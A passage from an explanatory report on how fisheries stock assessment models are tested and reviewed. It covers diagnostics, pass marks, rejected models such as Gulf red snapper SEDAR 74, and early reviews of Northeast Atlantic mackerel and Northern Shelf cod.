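| Hindcast, ages in the survey | 56–62% | 12–50% |

Convergence was the best guide to whether a model was correct, but only under heavy fishing. With light fishing, every model with four errors converged. The other rows include only models that converged, so they leave out some of the worst ones. The survey index was almost useless for telling correct models from incorrect ones, while the ages in the survey did better. This suggests that a plot of the model's line passing close to the survey points should not reassure reviewers too much, although it is probably the plot most people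 look at first.

Nearly all the models that failed several tests contained an error, so repeated failure is more informative than any single result. The percentages for individual combinations are rough because each is based on at most 16 data sets, so one model can change it by six points.

Some of the difference between the two experiments comes from the size of the errors. Kapur and colleagues chose each error to shift the estimate of depletion by about 10%, which meant setting M at about 0.19 or 0.21 when the true value was 0.20. Errors in real assessments can be far larger, as Punt's figures for indirect estimates of M suggest, and larger errors ought to be easier to detect. However, the simulated models had a hundred years of complete and unbiased data, which is more than analysts have for almost any real stock. The tests could easily perform worse on data with gaps and misreported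 catches. Neither experiment shows how well a panel of reviewers would do, since reviewers can also use their knowledge of the species and ask for further runs.

### Should there be fixed pass marks?

People make the final decision in the review systems described above, and none of those systems accepts or rejects a model on a complete set of scores. A single test, however, is used more like a pass mark. According to Kapur and colleagues, many management agencies choose among models by checking whether rho falls within the published limits. The scientists at the ICES inter-benchmark for Faroese stocks also had such limits in mind when they prepared simpler methods as a precaution.

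With fixed pass marks, two panels would reach the same result from the same numbers, and analysts would know in advance what they had to achieve. Participants who could guess which model gave the higher quota would find it harder to argue for it on technical grounds. Fixed marks would also help when there are too many models to examine individually, especially when scientists test a management procedure against a wide range of possible stocks. Kell and Winker report that the Atlantic tuna commission's scientific committee asked for guidelines on selecting, rejecting and weighting models ahead of its blue shark assessment.

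The main objection is that the existing marks poorly separate good models from bad ones. In simulations by Kapur and colleagues, the hindcast passed 66% of correct models and 54% of those with four errors. If half of all models were correct and half had four errors, rejecting every model that failed would reduce the share with errors only to 45%. Requiring a pass on all five data series would be worse still, because only about one correct model in eight would survive if the results were independent.

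The right limits for rho also depend on the stock. Under light fishing and highly variable recruitment, a quarter of the correct models fell outside the usual limits, compared with 19% of the models with four errors. A regulator who enforced the limits for such a stock would reject good models slightly more often than bad ones. The limits came from simulations of particular kinds of fish, so they may not work equally well for all others.

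A pass mark would also give analysts an incentive to build models that pass. They could add parameters until the residuals looked random, or drop a data source that the model predicts badly. Kapur and colleagues warn against switching to a simpler type of assessment just to pass the tests, because simple methods can lead to poor management. A failed model has to be compared with whatever would replace it, and a pass mark doesn't include that comparison.

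Kell and colleagues treat validation as a matter of degree. They suggest weighting each model by its prediction skill when several are combined, which avoids discarding a model that scores 1.01 while keeping one that scores 0.99. But a model with the wrong biomass can still get a large weight if it predicts the survey well, as either model in the invented example could.

Carvalho and colleagues, in the cookbook, call their four properties objective criteria but advise against accepting or rejecting a model on any one of them. They want assessment software to run the tests automatically and warn the analyst when one fails. Kapur and colleagues go further and discourage automatic pass marks for most tests. Convergence is the most reasonable exception, since every correct model in Kapur and colleagues' experiment converged, although Carvalho and colleagues accept that a sound model can have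 a large gradient. For the other tests, a fixed value would work better as a trigger for further review. The analyst would have to explain the failure and show how much it could change the catch limit, and the panel would decide whether the explanation was good enough.

Limits on rho may be better if they are calculated separately for each stock. Kapur and colleagues describe a proposal by Breivik and colleagues to calculate the normal range of rho for a particular model and its data, then check whether the observed value falls outside it. This would remove the unfairness of applying one range to every species. It would not solve the harder problem that a model with a normal rho can still give the wrong reference points.

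## When do panels reject a model, and what catch limit applies then?

Panels have no fixed pass marks, so past rejections are the best guide to what they will not accept. Punt and co-authors (2020) collected cases from seven jurisdictions. These cases show what kinds of fault have led to rejection, but because they aren't a random sample of reviews, they don't show how often panels reject models or how many models with similar faults pass.

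### What panels have refused

The assessment of vermilion rockfish, a reef fish of the US West Coast, failed because its results were extremely sensitive to the analysts' assumptions. Some sensitivity is normal. In the first section's invented example, managers could choose the lower of the two versions' limits and know roughly how much catch they might be giving up. But if equally defensible versions gave limits anywhere from 300 to 10,000 tonnes, whoever picked the version would in effect be picking the catch limit, and the data would have little influence on it.

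A model that is sensitive to one parameter can look stable if the analysts fix that parameter at a single value. The biomass estimate then comes with a narrow margin of error, because the software treats the fixed value as known. Reviewers need to ask which parameters the analysts fixed and see the results under other values.

A panel rejected the model for Georges Bank yellowtail flounder, a flatfish that the United States and Canada share, because of a retrospective pattern. Analysts can correct a moderate pattern by dividing the latest biomass estimate by 1 + Mohn's rho. An estimate of 10,000 tonnes becomes about 8,300 tonnes if rho is 0.2, but 4,000 tonnes if rho is 1.5. In the second case, the catch limit depends more on the correction than on the model. The correction also assumes that this year's error will equal the average of past errors. That may not hold, because analysts often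 don't know whether the pattern comes from unreported catches, a rise in natural mortality or a change in the survey.

The assessment of stripetail rockfish, a small West Coast species, gave a usable trend but could not establish how many fish there were. The difficulty was the survey's catchability, q, which is the survey's biomass estimate divided by the true biomass. In an invented example, a trawl survey's catch per square kilometre, multiplied by the area of the stock, gives 10,000 tonnes. If half the fish escape the net, q is 0.5 and the true biomass is 20,000 tonnes. If the survey samples mainly good habitat and the same density is applied to poor habitat, q could be 2 and the true biomass only 5,000 tonnes. The first surveys, done before fishing had much effect, gave 12,500 tonnes.

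| Invented example | q = 0.5 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass at the first surveys | 25,000 t | 6,250 t |
| Biomass now | 20,000 t | 5,000 t |
| Share of the early biomass that remains | 80% | 80% |
| Catch limit at 10% of biomass | 2,000 t | 500 t |

The unknown q cancels out when analysts divide one survey result by another, so they know that 80% of the early biomass remains. The catch limit still differs by a factor of four, depending on which stock size is right. Heavy fishing would show which it is, because a catch of 2,000 tonnes a year would soon deplete the smaller stock but not the larger one. A catch of only 100 tonnes would remove 2% of the smaller stock or 0.5% of the larger, and an ordinary survey could not detect the difference. Lightly fished stocks are therefore among the hardest to size. A wrong limit does little harm to them as long as nobody tries to catch the full amount.

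### Accepting part of a model

A panel can accept a model's trend while doubting its scale. The Pacific council's SSC accepted the assessment of Pacific sanddab, a small flatfish, for judging the stock's status but not for setting the catch limit. The invented example shows how both decisions can be right. Managers who know that 80% of the stock remains can conclude that it isn't overfished, but they need the biomass to set a limit in tonnes.

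This depends on q staying the same. If a new survey vessel catches fish 25% better than the old one, a stock that has fallen to 64% of its early biomass will appear to be at 80%. So a panel that accepts only the status still has to check the survey's history.

The same committee accepted the assessment of Pacific ocean perch, a rockfish. It has no fixed cutoff for how wide the uncertainty can be, so it has to judge for each stock whether the estimate of scale is good enough. This makes its decisions hard for analysts to predict.

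Reviewers can also accept a flawed model and ask for a wider safety margin, as they did with Pacific mackerel in 2015. On the West Coast, the margin between the overfishing limit (OFL) and the acceptable biological catch (ABC) follows from a formula:

ABC = OFL · exp(z · σ)

Here σ measures scientific uncertainty, as in the first section, and z depends on how large a chance of overfishing managers will accept. If they accept a 45% chance, z is −0.126, and the ABC is 94% of the OFL when σ is 0.5, 88% when σ is 1 and 78% when σ is 2.

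These reductions would correct little of the error in the first section's example, where the model gives a limit of 3,600 tonnes and the right one is 1,700. At the same 45% chance, σ would have to be about 6 to lower the limit to 1,700 tonnes. A wider margin is therefore a poor way to correct a model that reviewers believe is biased.

### What replaces a rejected model

In the cases Punt and co-authors describe, the fall-backs were to keep the old limit, rerun the last approved model with new data, apply a simple survey-based rule, or repair the model and review it again. A repair takes time, so managers usually need one of the other options in the meantime.

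The results can be very different. In another invented example, a stock had 10,000 tonnes of fish when managers set a catch limit of 1,000 tonnes, or 10% of the stock. It has since fallen to 5,000 tonnes, though nobody knows this. A new model estimates 7,000 tonnes, and the panel rejects it because of a retrospective pattern. The last approved model responds more slowly to the decline and estimates 9,000 tonnes.

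Over the past five years, the survey index was 100, 100, 100, 70 and 50. The simple rule divides the average of the last two values (60) by the average of the three before them (100), then multiplies the old limit by the result, 0.6. One version of the rule also caps any change at 20%.

| Invented example: basis for the limit | Catch limit | Share of the stock taken |
|---|---|---|
| True biomass, unknown to managers | 500 t | 10% |
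| Rejected model | 700 t | 14% |
| Old limit | 1,000 t | 20% |
| Last approved model with new data | 900 t | 18% |
| Survey rule | 600 t | 12% |
| Survey rule with a 20% cap | 800 t | 16% |

Punt and co-authors found that simpler methods were not always more cautious than the models they replaced. In the example, the rejected model would have allowed too much fishing, and only the uncapped survey rule does better than that model. The cap protects fishermen from cuts that a noisy survey might not justify, but here it delays a cut that the stock needs. If the stock had doubled instead, keeping the old limit would have been cautious, but the fleet would have lost catch unnecessarily.

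The fall-back can also influence the review. If everyone expects managers to keep a generous old limit, a fleet facing a cut has reason to hope the panel rejects the model. A panel may also hesitate to reject a poor model if the fall-back is a severe cut. SEDAR panels are not allowed to consider catches, so they cannot compare a model with its replacement, and the council's scientists have to do that later. It would help to agree on the fall-back before the review, much as scientists did for the Faroese stocks.

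### Gulf red snapper and the research track

Repairing a model can take years, as it has for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico. The previous assessment, SEDAR 52, divided the Gulf into two areas at the mouth of the Mississippi. Its successor, SEDAR 74, was a research track assessment, in which analysts build a model from scratch and reviewers examine its structure. The analysts add the final data and calculate the catch advice later, in a separate operational assessment. NOAA Fisheries' *SEDAR 74 Review* (2024) explains that the format was partly meant to reduce data providers' work, because analysts could build the model with preliminary data.

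The panel met in December 2023. It had three CIE reviewers, Patrick Cordue, Matt Cieri and Edwin Fuglebakk, and four members of the Gulf Council's SSC, including its chair, Jim Nance. They spent a day and a half on presentations and another day and a half on deliberations. The panel concluded that the model was not ready for an operational assessment "without considerable additional work" and would probably need another outside review.

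Much of the criticism concerned work the research track had left for later. The analysts presented no bridge from the old model, no projections, no judgment on the stock's status and no diagnostics for a final base model. The Southeast Fisheries Science Center answered that a bridge from two areas to three would have been hard to interpret, because a change in fit could come from the data or the extra area. It also argued that jittering, retrospective analysis, hindcasts and likelihood profiles were not relevant until the data were final. The analysts had presented residuals, parameter correlations and several sensitivity runs to the panel, and the CIE reviewers had not asked for more sensitivity runs during the workshop.

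The centre was right that a likelihood profile changes when the data change, but this supports the panel's verdict. If the main tests can't yet give a reliable result, reviewers have little basis for approving the model's structure. The analysts did report that the standard deviation of the normalised residuals was between 1.5 and 3.2 for three surveys in the western Gulf, which was also a warning sign. It should be close to 1 if the model misses the observations by about as much as sampling error would explain.

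### The composition data

The panel's most concrete objection concerned the composition data, which give the share of fish of each length or age in the catch. The analysts had used unweighted compositions, in which every measured fish counts equally. Suppose technicians measure 100 fish in each of two ports. Boats land 90,000 fish at the first port, where 10% are old, and 10,000 at the second, where half are old. The unweighted share of old fish is 30%, but the share weighted by landings is 14%. With the higher figure, the model would overestimate how many fish survive to old age and so underestimate mortality.

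The panel said it could not evaluate the model because proper weighting would change the fits and estimates too much. The science centre replied that weighting would have a limited effect because lengths varied little within each area, and that it had examined weighted age data in the assessment webinars. Running the model with and without weighting would have shown who was right. The centre planned to compare weighted and unweighted data more explicitly in the next assessment.

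The age samples had other problems. Before 2013, the centre aimed to age 100 fish from the commercial handline fleet in each landing region every two months. Most port samplers took about 30 fish per trip, so roughly three trips supplied the whole sample. Fish from one trip are often alike because the crew caught them in the same few places, so 100 fish from three trips give analysts less information than 100 fish from many trips. The zones technicians used to choose samples also did not match the boundaries in the new model.

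The analysts had used lengths instead of ages to describe which fish the commercial and recreational fleets catch, partly because of these doubts and partly because red snapper grow at very different rates. A fish as old as 15 can still be under the anglers' minimum size of 16 inches, so age is a poor guide to which fish anglers throw back. A main criticism of SEDAR 52 had been that it fitted the discards poorly, and the length-based version fitted them better.

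Using lengths corrected a fault that critics of SEDAR 52 had found, but lengths make it harder to distinguish the year classes that an age-structured model follows, and the next panel thought the analysts had lost more than they gained. NOAA Fisheries replied that the two versions estimated similar recruitment back to the mid-1990s, although it admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Ages from surveys still provided some of the information, but those samples began in 2001, ten years later than the fleet's.

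### Areas, the fish count and the catches

The three-area model added a second boundary at Cape San Blas in Florida. The area east of it had so little data from some parts of the fishery that the analysts borrowed parameter values from the central area. The panel suspected that the model had more parameters than the data could support and recommended going back to two areas. The science centre said it could do so. A working group had recommended the three areas, though not unanimously. The centre thought an outside review of that decision might have avoided the late dispute.

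The Great Red Snapper Count raised the problem of scale again. Congress had funded this study to estimate the absolute number of red snapper in the Gulf, which is the kind of information the stripetail assessment lacked. The analysts entered the study's estimates for 2018 with q fixed at 1, as if it had missed no fish and counted none twice. When they let the software estimate q, the model tended to fit the longer data series rather than the count.

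The reviewers called this use of the count premature, because nobody had measured the biases of its methods. If the count included only 80% of the fish, fixing q at 1 would pull the model towards a stock a fifth too small. The panel wanted a separate research team to work out a plausible range of q for each counting method. It wanted the analysts to use the count's length samples too, because it doubted that the count covered all fish aged two and over. The science centre questioned whether anyone could quantify the biases, and the length samples it had did not cover the whole Gulf. The panel also suggested using the count to check the finished assessment, but the centre answered that even that would need an accurate q.

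The centre rejected the panel's advice on catches. The reviewers wanted the model to match landings and discards closely, even if the figures were uncertain, because such models estimate biomass from what fishing removes. They also suggested adding discards to landings to reduce the number of parameters. The centre considered the recreational figures too uncertain for a close match. It also objected that a combined figure would not reflect the difference between open seasons, when anglers can keep fish, and closed seasons, when they have to release them. Reviewers of the assessment for scamp, another reef fish, had earlier asked for a model that separately estimates which fish each fleet keeps, so the two panels had given the centre conflicting advice.

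### The SSC keeps the three areas

The Gulf Council's SSC discussed the review on 27–28 February 2024, and all four SSC members who had served on the panel attended. *Review of SEDAR 74* (2024) records that the committee found the CIE reviewers unfamiliar with the stock and with the high uncertainty of the regional data. The committee opposed entering recreational landings without an allowance for error, and one member noted that federal standards require analysts to be open about uncertainty.

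A member also disagreed with the reviewers about steepness, which the analysts had fixed at 0.99. At that value, a spawning stock at a fifth of its unfished size still produces 99% of the unfished number of young fish. The reviewers had advised against fixing it there and also wanted the model to estimate natural mortality (M). The member replied that these parameters had consistently been hard to estimate in past assessments and strongly influence the results. An estimate may be unreliable, but fixing steepness at 0.99 makes the stock look very resilient regardless of the data.

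Some committee members preferred a model with two areas because the results would be less uncertain. Others argued that nobody had compared the two versions directly, that the working group had recommended three areas, and that the three-area model had converged. The SSC voted 14 to 9, with one abstention, to continue with three areas and to take account of the panel's criticisms "where appropriate and possible".

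Convergence is weak support for that decision, since badly wrong models can also converge. The lack of a direct comparison was a better argument, but it justified running both versions, not choosing the more complicated one. The committee did promise to explain any recommendation it decided not to pursue. The panel's findings were advisory, so the outside reviewers could decline to approve the model but could not decide the structure of its replacement.

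Few people defended the research track. NOAA Fisheries agreed that it had increased rather than reduced the work for data providers, and that reviewers find it difficult to judge a model's structure when so many inputs may still change. It also said that a full assessment without catch advice was frustrating and took a lot of staff time. The council's staff and Shannon Cass-Calay of the science centre told the SSC that the expected gains in efficiency had not appeared. Cass-Calay wanted the centre and the council to agree on the scope of each assessment instead of choosing from fixed types. SEDAR's 2026 procedures, which have optional components, are close to what she proposed.

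The main weakness of the red snapper review was the unfinished data. The review does not show that research tracks, which New England also has, always fail. Giving reviewers final data and full diagnostics would have avoided several of the panel's objections, but it would also have lost most of the time the format was supposed to save.

### SEDAR 98 and the limits in the meantime

Several SSC members saw no need for another CIE review. They preferred small working groups on the fish count and the recreational data that included people who had worked on the count. By May 2024, however, the committee was developing terms of reference for a benchmark assessment (Gulf Council, 2024), which became SEDAR 98. The first term of reference that SEDAR lists for the data workshop was to use the three-area model, the structure the previous panel had advised against.

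SEDAR held the data workshop in Mobile, Alabama, on 10–13 December 2024. Its schedule (SEDAR 2024), since revised several times, includes eight assessment webinars. At the last webinar, in the week of 27 April 2026, the panel had to decide whether the assessment would be ready for review that September, which gave it a chance to stop unfinished work before the reviewers travelled. By then SEDAR had postponed the review workshop by five months, from 21 April to 22–25 September.

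The data were still not entirely settled by the summer. SEDAR's document list (2026) shows that scientists updated their paper on the trawl survey index on 7 August 2026, a week after the draft assessment was due to reach the panel. The update may have corrected only the text. If it changed the index, the analysts would have had to rerun the model or show that the change was too small to matter.

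The review panel's report is due on 16 October 2026 and the complete assessment on 23 October, almost three years after the panel rejected the SEDAR 74 model. The outcome was still undecided when SEDAR updated its document list on 29 September. If the reviewers accept the assessment, it will still need the SSC's approval. The data end in 2023, so a catch limit for 2027 would depend on a projection from information already three years old.

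The analysts may also have to rerun the model soon afterwards. In February 2026, SEDAR (2026) listed red snapper for an "update lite", a quick revision linked to the federal survey of recreational catches. Two years earlier, SSC members had warned that changes to this survey could affect how they should interpret the assessment. Recreational fishing makes up a large share of the red snapper catch, so new estimates of past catches could change the estimated size of the stock even if the actual size stayed the same.

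Meanwhile, managers kept the fishery open under catch limits set without the SEDAR 74 model, because that assessment had produced no catch advice. For 2026, Louisiana's private anglers had an allocation of 882,439 pounds and had landed 79.5% of it by 19 July, according to the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Recreational Red Snapper Landing Estimates through July 19* (2026). Alabama's private anglers had a federal allocation of 664,552 pounds, according to NewsBreak's *Alabama’s Red Snapper Season Closes November 16* (2026).

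Managers could also change other rules without a new assessment. In July 2026 the Gulf Council completed a measure on the charter-boat season, *Modification to the Recreational For-hire Red Snapper Fishing Season* (2026). Louisiana estimates its landings every week from boat-ramp interviews and angler surveys, and closes the season when the catch approaches the allocation. This keeps the catch close to the limit, but only an assessment can show whether the limit still suits the stock.

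## What happens when an approved model fails before its next review?

Panels can refuse a model before anyone uses it, as they did with red snapper. When an approved model starts giving doubtful results, managers are already using it to set catch limits. They expect new advice by a fixed date, but a full benchmark takes more than a year. ICES had this problem with mackerel in 2018 and with North Sea cod in 2025.

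### Mackerel and the tagging data

Northeast Atlantic mackerel spawn west of Ireland and feed as far away as Greenland, so surveying the whole stock is difficult and expensive. According to ICES's *Reviewing stock assessment methods for Northeast Atlantic mackerel* (2019), scientists therefore also use tagging to estimate its size. Since 2011 they have released mackerel with small radio-frequency (RFID) tags, which scanners in fish-processing factories detect. If the scanners find few tags among many fish, the stock must be large.

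The model approved in the 2017 benchmark was the first to use these tags. In September 2018 the expert group added another year of data and found that the tags now influenced the result much more. Nielsen, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Interbenchmark Workshop on the assessment of northeast Atlantic mackerel (IBPNEAMac)*, report that leaving the tags out substantially changed the assessment of the stock, and that the group felt ill prepared to explain why. The group recommended a review to the Advisory Committee. ICES still used the approved model in October, when it advised a catch 42% lower than it had the year before.

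One possible fault was tag loss. To estimate how many fish were in the sea when the tags went out, analysts can multiply the number of tags released by the number of fish scanned, then divide by the number of tags found. This works if tagged and untagged fish die at the same rate. Suppose instead that a fifth of the remaining tags disappear each year because fish shed them or die from carrying them. In this invented example, the stock stays at 2 billion fish and the factories scan their catch in 2018.

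| Year of release | Years at sea | Tags left, as a share of those expected | Estimated stock in the year of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4 | 41% | 4.9 billion |
| 2015 | 3 | 51% | 3.9 billion |
| 2016 | 2 | 64% | 3.1 billion |
| 2017 | 1 | 80% | 2.5 billion |

A stable stock appears to have halved in three years. The mackerel model also estimated how many fish survive tagging, but a single survival rate would correct only the average level, not the false decline. If analysts use only fish caught within two years of release, the error is about the same for every release year and most of the false decline disappears.

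### The inter-benchmark of 2019

ICES organised an inter-benchmark, the shorter procedure it used at the time for repairs. Participants met in Copenhagen in December 2018, held two web meetings and finished in the Netherlands on 7 March 2019, about six months after the expert group noticed the problem. They came from 15 countries and included industry scientists, managers and outside reviewers. Anyone with an interest could attend but was expected to contribute.

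The group could not confirm tag loss from the data, but in case tags were being lost, it limited the analysis to fish caught one or two years after release. It also dropped releases from before 2013, when the scanners covered too little of the fishing area, and fish under five years old, which may not have mixed fully with the rest of the stock.

The group left some problems for later. Experienced technicians agreed on the age of only about 41% of fish aged seven or older, but this had little effect on the estimated stock, so the group recommended improvements without delaying the repair.

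The new estimate of stock size comes from FiskerForum's *SPFA welcomes NE Atlantic mackerel stock review*. The old catch advice is in slides from a stakeholder meeting, *Working Group II* (2019), and the new advice is in ICES's *Norway special request for revised 2019 advice on mackerel (Scomber scombrus)* (2019).

| Mackerel | Before the inter-benchmark | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated stock | 2.30 million t | 4.16 million t |
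| Biomass trigger | 2.57 million t | 2.50 million t |
| FMSY | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Advised catch for 2019 | 318,403 t | 770,358 t |

The reference points hardly changed, but the stock moved from below the trigger to well above it. At 2.30 million tonnes, it was 89% of the old trigger, so the control rule would have reduced F from 0.21 to about 0.19. After the repair, the rule applied the full F of 0.23. Together, the 22% rise in F and the 81% rise in biomass would make the catch about 2.2 times as large, which accounts for most of the actual 2.4-fold increase.

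When ICES published the workshop's report on 4 April 2019, it had not yet changed its advice and was discussing the implications with managers. It issued the higher figure after Norway asked for revised advice. Industry stakeholders had also wanted a revision, and at their February meeting they had discussed getting the coastal states to ask ICES for a new evaluation.

Ian Gatt, chief executive of the Scottish Pelagic Fishermen's Association, welcomed the result as a "rigorous independent scientific reassessment" and said it matched what fishermen were seeing at sea. Gatt also co-wrote the workshop's report, so "independent" overstates the review's distance from the industry. His participation doesn't show that the repair was wrong, since the group had technical reasons for each change. Nielsen and colleagues report that the group made every decision by consensus, yet their report also contains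 a minority statement and the group's reply to it.

### Mackerel after the repair

ICES warned in April 2019 that the assessment might remain unstable until its short data series grew longer. It expected a new egg survey later that year, which could change the assessment again. The expert group used the repaired model that autumn. The repair had greatly increased the estimated size of the stock, but the group's report, *Working Group on Widely Distributed Stocks (WGWIDE)*, still shows the spawning stock declining since 2015.

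The full benchmark of 2025 raised the estimate again. ICES reports a spawning stock 60% larger and fishing mortality 26% lower than in previous assessments, mainly because the group revised natural mortality (M). In the invented example from the first section, a higher M also raised the stock estimate and lowered the fishing mortality estimate. The group also converted the tagging data into an index of abundance for each age, so that the model could use them like survey data. It was still concerned that the model fitted the catch data too closely.

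A larger biomass estimate did not guarantee a larger catch. The benchmark had also recalculated the reference points, and it had left the stock's trend much the same. After the drafting group replaced the benchmark's recruitment assumption, ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, less than a quarter of its revised figure for 2019. The advice for 2027 doubled to 352,938 tonnes, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*.

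The same benchmark covered Norwegian spring-spawning herring. Scientists added tagging data and another index of young fish, and split a survey of the spawning grounds into two series because its catchability had changed. The advised herring catch for 2027 is 588,004 tonnes, a rise of 10.1%. Because this advice is for the second year after the benchmark, the increase may come more from new data than from the new method.

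### Cod: three substocks and a forecasting error

Northern Shelf cod are the cod of the North Sea, the west of Scotland, the Skagerrak and the eastern English Channel. ICES's *Actionable advice for genetic sampling of Northern Shelf cod substocks* (2026) explains that scientists have assessed them since 2023 as three substocks, Northwestern, Southern and Viking. The substocks spawn separately early in the year and may mix at other times. In summer, neither a trawler's crew nor the scientists who sample its catch can tell which substock the cod belong to without genetic data.

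Tagging data from 1961 to 2015 suggest that few cod leave their substock's area, but the tagging covered only part of that area, and nobody knows which substock the tagged fish came from. The three-substock model probably represents the biology better than a single-stock model, but it needs information on mixing that nobody has collected.

A different kind of failure affected the advice for 2025. ICES issued the advice in June 2024, then found an error in the program that forecasts the three substocks and lowered the advised catch (see FiskerForum's *Downward revision of ICES Northern Shelf Cod advice*). This kind of forecast simulates many possible futures from the latest estimates and calculates the risk to the stock at each level of catch.

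Most of the reviewers' tests would miss such an error. Convergence, residuals and Mohn's rho all describe how the model fits past data, and the forecast is run after the fit. Even a hindcast would miss the error unless the analysts ran it with the same forecasting program. Reviewers can approve a good method without knowing that the code does something else. The coding error in the 2015 haddock assessment was of the same kind.

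Checking the code is a separate job from reviewing the method. Analysts can compare two independently written versions of the program, and they can run it on a small invented stock whose correct catch limit somebody has worked out by hand. Neither check would have helped with mackerel in 2018, because the problem was in the data and assumptions.

### Zero catch for 2026

ICES's *Cod in Subarea 4, divisions 6.a and 7.d, and Subdivision 20* (2025) gives two versions of the advice for 2026. The precautionary version is zero catch for all three substocks. The other applies the precautionary considerations only to the Southern substock and allows 12,280 tonnes in total, made up of 8,670 tonnes of Northwestern cod, 3,610 tonnes of Viking cod and no Southern cod.

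The Southern substock was already below Blim, the level under which its reproduction is likely to suffer. ICES estimated a 44% chance that it would still be below Blim in 2027 even if nobody caught any cod. Under the second version, the chance rose to 67%. Fleets would inevitably catch some Southern cod while fishing for the others, so the zero catch in that version was never realistic. Fishing in January to March, when the substocks separate to spawn, might reduce the risk, but ICES had not measured the side effects.

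The Shetland Fishermen's Association called a possible zero quota "fleet-ending madness" (SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea*). Its chair, James Anderson, said businesses surrounded by cod would not survive tying up their boats for a year. The association also pointed to technical errors and uncertainty in ICES's work and wanted to keep the 2025 quota. It argued that further cuts would not help the stock grow, and proposed measures including larger closed areas around spawning grounds (Fry Magazine's *ICES recommends zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026*).

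The complaint about errors had some basis, but the known forecasting error had made the advice too high, so correcting it gave no reason to allow more fishing. Uncertainty about mixing is a better objection to the model, but it doesn't show that the Southern substock is healthier than ICES thinks. If the substocks mix more than the model assumes, a quota meant for Northwestern cod would do more harm to Southern cod.

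### The tiger team

The Advisory Committee had already decided that the model needed attention, and it ordered a review-level benchmark, the middle of ICES's three levels. It assigned the work to a "tiger team", a group of specialists assembled to solve one problem. According to ICES's *Tiger team tackles Northern Shelf cod challenges* (2025), the team started in September 2025 under Steven Cadrin, an American scientist. The committee's chair, Colm Lordan, coordinated the selection of members, who included scientists from the expert group that assesses the cod and specialists from elsewhere.

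ICES chose this level because it is faster than a full benchmark. The team was to review the data and the current model, then produce a revised assessment and forecast for the 2027 advice. It would leave longer-term research for the next full benchmark. The work was due to finish in August 2026, but ICES's *Tiger team updates on progress towards addressing Northern Shelf cod challenges* (2026) gives a revised date of September.

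ICES's observer rules do not provide for stakeholder observers at review-level benchmarks, so fishing organisations and environmental groups could not watch the team at work. ICES instead offered them update meetings, including on 18 December 2025 and 7 May 2026, and invited input from the industry. A skipper can tell the scientists at such a meeting that cod have moved, but cannot see whether the team tests the idea or why it rejects an alternative model.

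The new advice came out on 9 October 2026 and again has two versions. Norway's Institute of Marine Research gives the figures in *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (2026).

| Advised cod catch | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary version, all substocks | 0 t | 0 t |
| Second version: Northwestern | 8,670 t | 3,704 t |
| Second version: Viking | 3,610 t | 4,870 t |
| Second version: Southern | 0 t | 0 t |
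| Second version: total | 12,280 t | 8,574 t |

The Northwestern substock is now below the critical level, as is the Southern one. Its limit fell by 57% in the second version, while the Viking limit rose by 35%. ICES had planned to use the tiger team's revised assessment for this advice, so the changes may reflect the new method, another year of data or both. A stepwise comparison of the old and new models would show how much each contributed. The review did not produce the larger quota that the industry wanted.

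The team also could not supply the missing data. In February 2026 ICES set out a plan to collect genetic samples of cod from catches and surveys, starting with pilot studies that year if possible. The full plan will take at least three years and depends on funding. Until it is complete, another review could choose better assumptions about mixing but would still have little evidence to test them against.

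### What starts an early review, and what it gives up

No fixed limit triggered the mackerel or cod review. In the mackerel case, scientists noticed that the result depended too much on one data source, and in the cod case, the committee was uncertain about the structure and mixing of the stock. In the Faroe Islands case, the problem was a retrospective pattern. The lack of a fixed limit leaves room for judgment, which is useful because no single diagnostic would have caught all three problems. But it also means an early review depends on someone in the expert group running the right test and being willing to report that the group's own model has a problem.

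As with full benchmarks, the Advisory Committee decides and governments can make requests. Fishing organisations and conservation groups have to persuade the committee or a government, which is easier for an industry with a valuable fishery. Mackerel catches were worth more than €1 billion a year at first sale, according to ICES's *Creating a research roadmap for Northeast Atlantic mackerel* (2019). A stock with no organised fleet to lobby for it might wait longer for the same attention.

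| | Mackerel, 2018–2019 | Northern Shelf cod, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Inter-benchmark | Review-level benchmark |
| Main question | How to use the tagging data | How to model and advise on mixing substocks |
| Length of the work | About 3 months of meetings | About 12 months |
| Stakeholders | Could take part | Could attend update meetings only |
| Advice issued while the problem was open | Cut of 42% | Zero catch, or 12,280 t |

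The mackerel repair took less time than the cod repair, even though its meetings were more open. Its questions were also narrower, so closing the cod review may still have saved time. The mackerel review does show that a short review can admit outsiders. ICES might reasonably keep people with an interest in the quota out of the final decisions, but it could still let observers follow the discussion without a vote, as SEDAR does at its public panels.

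ICES's guidelines call for a review group from outside the expert group, but the tiger team is formally a subgroup of the expert group and includes some of its members. An outside chair and additional specialists reduce the risk that the team will defend old choices, but they do not replace reviewers who had no part in building the new model. ICES's two announcements of the team's work name no such reviewers.

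Advice for both stocks also came from the approved model while scientists were questioning it. Keeping the approved model is the simplest fallback, and it avoids changing the method under pressure mid-season. The danger depends on whether the model underestimates or overestimates the stock. If the 2019 repair was right, the old mackerel model would have held the fleet's catch below what the stock could support. A model that overestimated the stock would have allowed overfishing until the review ended.

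### When ICES reopens advice

ICES can revise advice it has already issued without changing the model. Its main rules for this, the *Technical Guidelines* (2016) on reopening, apply when research surveys produce new results. Scientists check whether the results significantly change the estimate of the young year classes entering the fishery. If they do, the stock becomes a candidate for new advice.

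The rules suit the North Sea calendar. ICES issues much of its advice in June, before the summer surveys, so the forecast has to estimate the number of young fish from very little sampling. Suppose older fish are expected to provide 5,000 tonnes of next year's catch and an average year class of young fish another 3,000 tonnes. If the summer survey then finds half as many young fish as usual, the limit should fall from 8,000 to 6,500 tonnes. ICES's *Workshop on the North Sea reopening protocol* describes how scientists have compared the survey with the forecast each autumn under a protocol from 2008. In the workshop's report, ICES rated the protocol's past results acceptable for cod, haddock, plaice and sole, but less so for whiting and saithe.

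The protocol updates one input to the forecast without changing the approved method, so it would not have corrected the mackerel model's use of tags. The mackerel advice changed because a government made a special request after the inter-benchmark, and the cod advice for 2025 changed because ICES found an error. ICES should make clear whether a revision came from a new survey result, which is a normal part of forecasting, or from a failure such as a coding error or a poorly chosen data weight. Otherwise, fishermen who see three changes to a published figure may conclude that the science is unreliable.

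### Whether managers followed the advice

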